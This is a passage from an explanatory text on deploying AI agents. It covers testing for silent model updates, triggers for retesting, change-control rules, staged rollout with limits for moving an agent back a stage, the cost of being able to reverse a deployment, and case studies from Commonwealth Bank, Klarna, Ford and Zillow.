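Vendors can change a model, or the software around it, without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of this, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent, largely because the later version put formatting marks around its code. That change would have broken a customer's product if it ran the answers directly, but would have made little difference if it removed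 the marks first. The study no longer describes OpenAI's current models, but customers still face the same risk.

Guan and colleagues report a later study in which GPT-4 took a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer to 25.5 per cent of the questions. Some of those differences may not come from an update, because a language model's answers also vary between runs on the same day. To measure the effect of time, a tester has to know how many answers change between runs of an unchanged model.

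More recent but indirect evidence comes from the interviewing agent. When the vendor launched a new model on 23 April, the index moved by only 0.02 standard deviations, apparently because the agent used fixed version names. But Zhang and Esposito can't rule out a silent update as the cause of the jump in late May, so fixed names may not have protected the agent from other changes.

A company can check for silent updates by running the same requests every night. For the travel company, 50 requests at €0.20 each would cost €10 a night. It should first run them several times in one day to see how many answers vary by chance. If two usually differ and one night nine do, something has changed in the model, its hidden instructions or the tools. Because the requests never change, this check can't detect a change in customers. Staff also have to update the expected answers whenever a rule changes.

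### Events that should trigger a retest

Some events should lead to a test at once, whatever the schedule. For the travel company, these would include:

| Event | What to test |
|---|---|
| A refund rule changes | Requests on both sides of the start date, including tickets still under the old rule |
| A supplier updates a tool | One case for each change in the release notes, on a copy of the live agent with its memory |
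| The vendor changes the model, or the nightly answers shift | A full set of fresh cases, including the confidence threshold |
| Staff edit the agent's instructions or a help page it reads | The requests the edit concerns, and a sample of all others |
| The company adds an airline, product or language | A shadow trial, with staff handling the requests in the meantime |
| The mix or number of requests leaves its usual range | A marked sample from that same day |
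| The agent makes a severe error | Similar requests, which go to staff until the cause is clear |

A retest can sometimes be small. If a supplier renames one field, 30 well-chosen requests may be enough to show that the agent still reads it correctly. They aren't enough to show that overall reliability still meets the target, so the company should record the two results separately. A new model version requires the full test because it can change everything at once, including what a confidence score of 85 means.

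A new marker is also a reason to run a check, in this case on the marking. The old and new markers should both mark the same batch before anyone compares the new marker's results with last month's.

### Official rules and guidance

Medical device regulators have a procedure for deciding in advance which changes need review. In the United States, a manufacturer must normally make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to an approved device. This works rather badly for software that manufacturers want to update often. Since a December 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

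The FDA's guidance of December 2024 asks for a plan in which the manufacturer describes the planned modifications, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might permit the release of a version retrained on images from new scanners only if its accuracy on a specified test set stays above a stated level. A change that the plan doesn't describe, such as using the device for another disease, would need its own review.

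The travel company could write a one-page version. Under it, a maintainer may correct the wording of a help page after the agent passes a short automatic test. A new tool version requires the test from the table above and a second person's approval. A new model, a higher payment limit or a wider envelope goes to the manager responsible for the agent, with full results. It is easier to agree on these rules in advance than when a supplier is days away from closing its old interface.

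A change control plan covers changes that an organisation makes, but not outside changes such as a storm or a new kind of fraud. Bank supervisors have dealt with outside changes for longer. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks to monitor their models continually and to review each one at least once a year. A year would be far too long between tests of the refund agent. With a €2,000 test, the formula gives a one-year interval only if expected losses grow by about €1.50 a week. But the annual review was broader than a test, and covered whether the model still worked as intended and whether the bank's checks on it were adequate.

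*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the main US document on monitoring AI in 2026, describes what is missing more than it explains what to do. For the report, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature. The report sorts the problems into gaps, barriers and open questions, and quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods. A company that wants a number for its testing interval still has to work it out from its own test costs, errors and records of change.

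## How should a deployment be introduced, and what happens when it has to be reversed?

When a retest goes badly, the travel company can send every request back to its clerks only if it still employs enough of them, so before launch it should plan how to reverse the deployment. One way to do this is to introduce the agent in stages and give it more freedom only as the evidence supports it.

### Five stages

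A plan for the travel company might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence needed to advance | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Decides live requests, but nobody uses its output | The lower confidence bound reaches the 95 per cent target on about 1,000 fresh requests | A severe error, or a result below the target |
| Advice only | Drafts an answer, and a clerk decides and enters the refund | Clerks with drafts are faster than clerks without them and at least as accurate | Clerks catch fewer than 70 of 100 planted errors |
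| Action with approval | Prepares the payment and makes it once a clerk approves | 3,000 payments without a double payment or a wrong recipient | Either of these errors |
| Limited autonomy | Settles refunds of up to €100 with a confidence score of 85 or more, for a random half of eligible requests | Three months with no more errors and complaints than clerks have on the other half | 14 or more errors in a weekly sample of 200 |
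| Wider autonomy | Settles every request inside the operating envelope with a score of 85 or more | A new shadow trial for each kind of request the company wants to add | The same weekly limit, a severe error, or a change that requires a retest |

The numbers are judgements, but the company should write them down before the first stage, because a manager who has announced a launch date will be tempted to accept a slightly worse result.

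Each stage tests something the previous one couldn't. The advice stage shows what clerks do with the agent's drafts, which a shadow trial doesn't. In the action-with-approval stage, the agent uses the real payment tool for the first time. If it makes 3,000 payments without paying twice or paying the wrong recipient, we can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of such errors is below about one in 1,000.

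With limited autonomy, the agent answers customers without anyone checking its answers. The company randomly assigns some eligible requests, perhaps 2,000 a month, to the agent and the rest to clerks. Both groups of requests arrive under the same weather, fares and rules, so a clear difference in errors or repeat calls is probably due to the agent. If every eligible request went to the agent, the company could only compare the agent's results with those from an earlier month, when the requests may have been different.

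The early stages save little money, because a clerk still looks at every request. Each month of full approval costs about €36,000 more than automation with escalation (€7.20 per request instead of €3.56), so the company shouldn't stay at that stage once it has the evidence to move on. It can skip stages for work that is easy to correct, such as sorting messages into folders.

### Going back a stage

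To apply the weekly limit, clerks work out from scratch the answers to 200 of the agent's accepted requests, at a cost of about €1,200. If the agent is right 97 per cent of the time, the sample should contain about six errors, and would reach the limit of 14 by chance about once in six years. If accuracy dropped to 88 per cent, as in the example of the missed refund rule, the first full week's sample would have about a 99 per cent chance of reaching the limit. If it dropped to 92 per cent, the chance would be about three in four each week.

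The manager responsible for the agent should move it back as soon as it crosses the limit, without waiting to find out why, because that may take weeks. If the alarm is false, the company has paid for some unnecessary reviews, which is cheaper than leaving a real fault in place.

Clerks also have to take over requests that the agent has started, and find the customers it has already treated wrongly. At 88 per cent accuracy, the agent makes about 190 errors a week among the requests it settles alone under wider autonomy, and about 55 under limited autonomy, where it settles 2,000 requests a month. The company needs a record of which version of the agent settled each request, and under which rule, so it can recheck the affected ones.

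### How much autonomy firms allow

In 2025, developers mostly gave their deployed agents little autonomy. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot. Of the deployed agents, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance.

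Several of these teams limited their agents in ways that correspond to the stages above. One agent investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Others can write changes, which must pass automatic checks in an isolated copy of the system before they reach the live one. Some systems require a person's approval at critical steps. In two cases, a second model scores the agent's responses, experts handle those with low scores, and the team checks a random sample of the rest. Interviewed teams also reported launching agents among their own employees first, where errors do less harm and an expert is nearby.

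The number of steps is only a rough measure of autonomy. The travel company's agent needs about five steps to settle a refund, so it would count among the 68 per cent even if no one saw the request. An agent that reads 40 documents and writes a summary takes more steps but can do less damage.

Only 39 per cent of the surveyed teams compared their agent with the software or people that would otherwise do the work. The others had little basis for saying that their agents, even if good, did better than the old process.

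The researchers found respondents through their own networks and events about agents, and teams with failed projects had less reason to answer. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed. Models have improved since the survey, and firms may now let agents run longer. The survey is better evidence of how teams limit risk than of how much autonomy is typical in late 2026.

### The value of being able to return

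Before the launch, settling 10,000 requests a month takes €60,000 of clerks' time. Under automation with escalation, clerks review 3,000 drafts a month for €12,000, which frees €48,000 of their time. The company could immediately dismiss the clerks it no longer needs, or keep them for the first three months of wider autonomy at a cost of €144,000, minus the value of any other work they do.

Suppose the company dismisses the clerks, and the agent is then right on only 80 per cent of the answers it finishes alone. The company has to withdraw the agent, but hiring and training new clerks costs €150,000 and takes four months. Until they are ready, it keeps running the faulty agent, which costs €2.90 more per request than staff would, or €116,000 in total. Dismissing the clerks first therefore costs €266,000 if the agent fails and nothing if it works.

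| Chance that the agent fails | Expected loss from dismissing clerks first | Cost of keeping them if other work is worth half their pay | Cost of keeping them if it is worth 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €26,600 | €72,000 | €14,400 |
| 30% | €79,800 | €72,000 | €14,400 |

If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of failing and the clerks have little else to do, keeping all of them costs more than it is worth. If another department can use them, keeping them is cheaper even at 10 per cent. The earlier stages help by reducing the chance of failure before the company does something it can't easily undo. The company can also stop replacing people who leave, which saves money more slowly but keeps some ability to go back while it learns how the agent performs.

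The cost of return in this example may be too low. People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI* reports a 2026 survey for SHL, a talent management company, in which nearly half of US workers said they would want a significant pay rise before going back to an employer that had laid them off. Fewer than 7 per cent said they would refuse outright. People may not do what they say in a survey, but former clerks would probably not come back on the old terms. CPA Practice Advisor's *9 in 10 HR Leaders Regret AI-Driven Layoffs, New Survey Finds* reports that a third of the HR professionals surveyed by the outplacement firm Careerminds said they had lost critical skills through AI-led layoffs.

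Staff alone can't reverse a deployment if the old process has disappeared. Clerks also need current written rules, working access to the booking system and some recent practice. Older software needs to stay available too. One team in the 2025 interviews ran older models alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break its agent's workflow.

### Calls at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. The staff's union said calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime and team leaders had to answer phones. The union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal.

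In August the bank restored the jobs. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs had never been redundant. In *WIN*, a notice to members, the Finance Sector Union says management admitted it hadn't properly considered that a rise in calls would last for months. The union was a party to the dispute, and the bank's own statement doesn't mention call volumes.

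None of this shows that the bot handled calls badly. The bank and the union could both have been right about call volumes. Suppose the bot settles 2,000 calls a week, as the bank claims, but customers make 3,000 more for unrelated reasons. Staff would still receive 1,000 more calls than before. The bank seems to have made a mistake in measurement or planning, which rising demand exposed. To measure the bot's effect, it could have sent a random tenth of callers straight to staff and compared how many calls per customer, including repeat calls, reached a person in each group.

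The reversal was also fairly easy because it came within weeks. The 45 employees could stay in their jobs, move within the bank or still take the redundancy payment. If the bank had noticed the problem a year later, most of them would probably have been working elsewhere.

### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its customer service chatbot did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. He said Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising the work, and that this had lowered quality (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

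His explanation suggests a measurement problem. Klarna could count the chats its bot finished and the wages it saved, but neither figure measures how well the bot helped customers. The bot seems to have been limited more than inaccurate. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it, found that it recited the company's documents accurately and quickly passed him to a person. Klarna didn't attribute the loss of quality to a change in its customers or products. It published no figures on the loss, so outsiders can't tell how large it was.

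Klarna then changed who handled some conversations but otherwise continued to automate, so "reversal" overstates what happened. The new scheme had two freelance agents when Siemiatkowski announced it, and Klarna called itself "still AI-first". The company was also still outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents, as PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports. By November 2025 the company said that the chatbot did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million (GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025)). In February 2026 Klarna reported that its total workforce had shrunk by 49 per cent since late 2022.

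### Experienced engineers at Ford

Ford had relied increasingly on automated quality systems and wasn't getting the results it wanted. In SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Ford vice president Charles Poon said the company had mistakenly expected that giving its AI the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Those requirements left out much of what experienced engineers knew about how parts fail. As in the refund example, the tools had written instructions that didn't cover everything the company wanted.

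Over three years Ford added about 350 experienced specialists, who now run weekly design reviews and have reprogrammed some of the AI tools. Many were former employees, and others came from suppliers. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* reproduces a later statement in which Ford described the group as a mix of internal promotions and new talent. Neither account says that Ford had dismissed these people and given their work to AI, although the Tom's Guide headline *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* claims roughly that.

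Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of initial quality, which covers the first three months of ownership. How much the specialists contributed is hard to tell, because Ford had also merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams under one manager in 2023. Ford is still the most recalled carmaker in the United States. Recalls often concern older cars, so they are slow to reflect changes in design work, and a company that cuts experienced staff may not see the effect on recalls for years.

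### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property website, bought homes directly from their owners, then renovated and resold them. To set its offers, it had to predict what each home would sell for months later. On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing the business because home prices had been much less predictable than it expected. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million and planned to cut a quarter of its staff, who numbered more than 6,400 according to Michigan Public (2021).

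Growth in home sales had slowed quickly. Fortune (2021) reports that in Zillow's main price range it fell from 48 per cent in May 2021 to about 3 per cent. Zillow told investors that it had aimed to keep its average result per home within 2 percentage points of breaking even, but the result had swung from a gain of 5.76 per cent to a loss of 5 to 7 per cent. The slowdown affected the whole market, but Zillow's main competitor, Opendoor, was still selling homes in Phoenix for more than it had paid. Zillow's pricing and its decision to expand must therefore also have contributed to its losses.

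Zillow said on the same call that it had tested its approach on historical data and simulations. Such tests can miss how sellers react to an offer. Suppose homes are worth $400,000, and a model offers $20,000 too much for half of them and $20,000 too little for the other half. The model's average error is zero, but if 90 per cent of owners accept the high offers and 30 per cent accept the low ones, the company buys three overpriced homes for every underpriced one and overpays by an average of $10,000 per home.

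The share of owners who accept an offer is therefore a useful warning sign. Inman (2021) cites an anonymous employee who said Zillow was buying 74 per cent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, while executives wanted 50 to 60 per cent. Employees also described pressure to catch up with Opendoor. These sources are unnamed, but purchases did accelerate, from 4,162 homes in all of 2020 to 15,000 in the first nine months of 2021. A rule that halted expansion once acceptances exceeded 60 per cent might have limited the losses before anyone knew whether the model or the market was at fault.

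Switching off the buying didn't end Zillow's losses. In the third quarter it had bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, partly because it couldn't renovate and resell them fast enough. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it was already committed to buying in the fourth quarter. The travel company's refunds are small and final, so stopping the agent prevents most further damage. An agent that signs contracts needs a limit on its total open commitments as well as on each contract.

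### What rehiring surveys measure

These cases can't show how often companies reverse a deployment, and a widely quoted figure from a survey of about 2,000 US hiring managers by the staffing firm Robert Half is ambiguous. International Business Times UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* reports that 32 per cent said their organisation had cut a role because of AI and then brought it back, but describes this both as a share of all managers and as a share of those who had cut a role. The first reading would mean about 640 managers, while the second would mean about 128 if, for example, one manager in five had cut a role.

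Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* gives the figure as "3 in 10 employers", which leaves unclear whether it covers all employers or only those that had cut jobs. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 20 per cent of 321 customer service leaders had reduced their workforce. If other industries are similar, the 32 per cent who cut a role and then restored it can't be a share of all managers. The Canadian version is clearer, reporting that 34 per cent of employers that had cut jobs later reinstated them or created very similar ones (HRD's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?*).

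Rehiring also doesn't always mean that the AI failed. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course*, 38 per cent of the Canadian managers cited growing business demand, the same share that cited a need for more human oversight than expected. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Employment records give a much lower number, though it measures something different. Jacobs reports in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* that the analytics firm Visier found that 5.3 per cent of laid-off employees at 142 companies later returned to the same employer. This figure covers layoffs for any reason and leaves out roles filled by new hires.

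Whether the travel company should keep its clerks can depend on whether the risk of failure is closer to 10 or 30 per cent, and the company can't determine that from any of these surveys. Its own results from the limited stage are much better evidence, because they concern its agent and its refunds.

### Deployments that companies kept

Failures, such as the one that led a bank to apologize to 45 employees, attract more reporting than systems that keep working. Companies add to the reported successes by announcing savings that outsiders can't check, as Klarna did with its figure of 853 agents. Counting published successes and failures is therefore a poor way to estimate how common either is.

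Ford kept and expanded some of its AI while it was adding the specialists. One system uses ordinary smartphones to check hose and electrical connections on the assembly line. The system runs in 33 plants with more than 1,000 cameras, according to company figures reported in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). When it finds a fault, it alerts an operator, who can correct the connection before the part moves on. Ford hasn't said how many faults the cameras miss or how many alerts are false.

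AI support in Swedish breast screening, which many regions have begun to adopt, is better documented because of the randomised trial described earlier. If the AI is withdrawn, screening falls back to double reading, which requires enough radiologists. A region that cut radiologist numbers because AI reduced the number of readings would therefore make it harder to go back.
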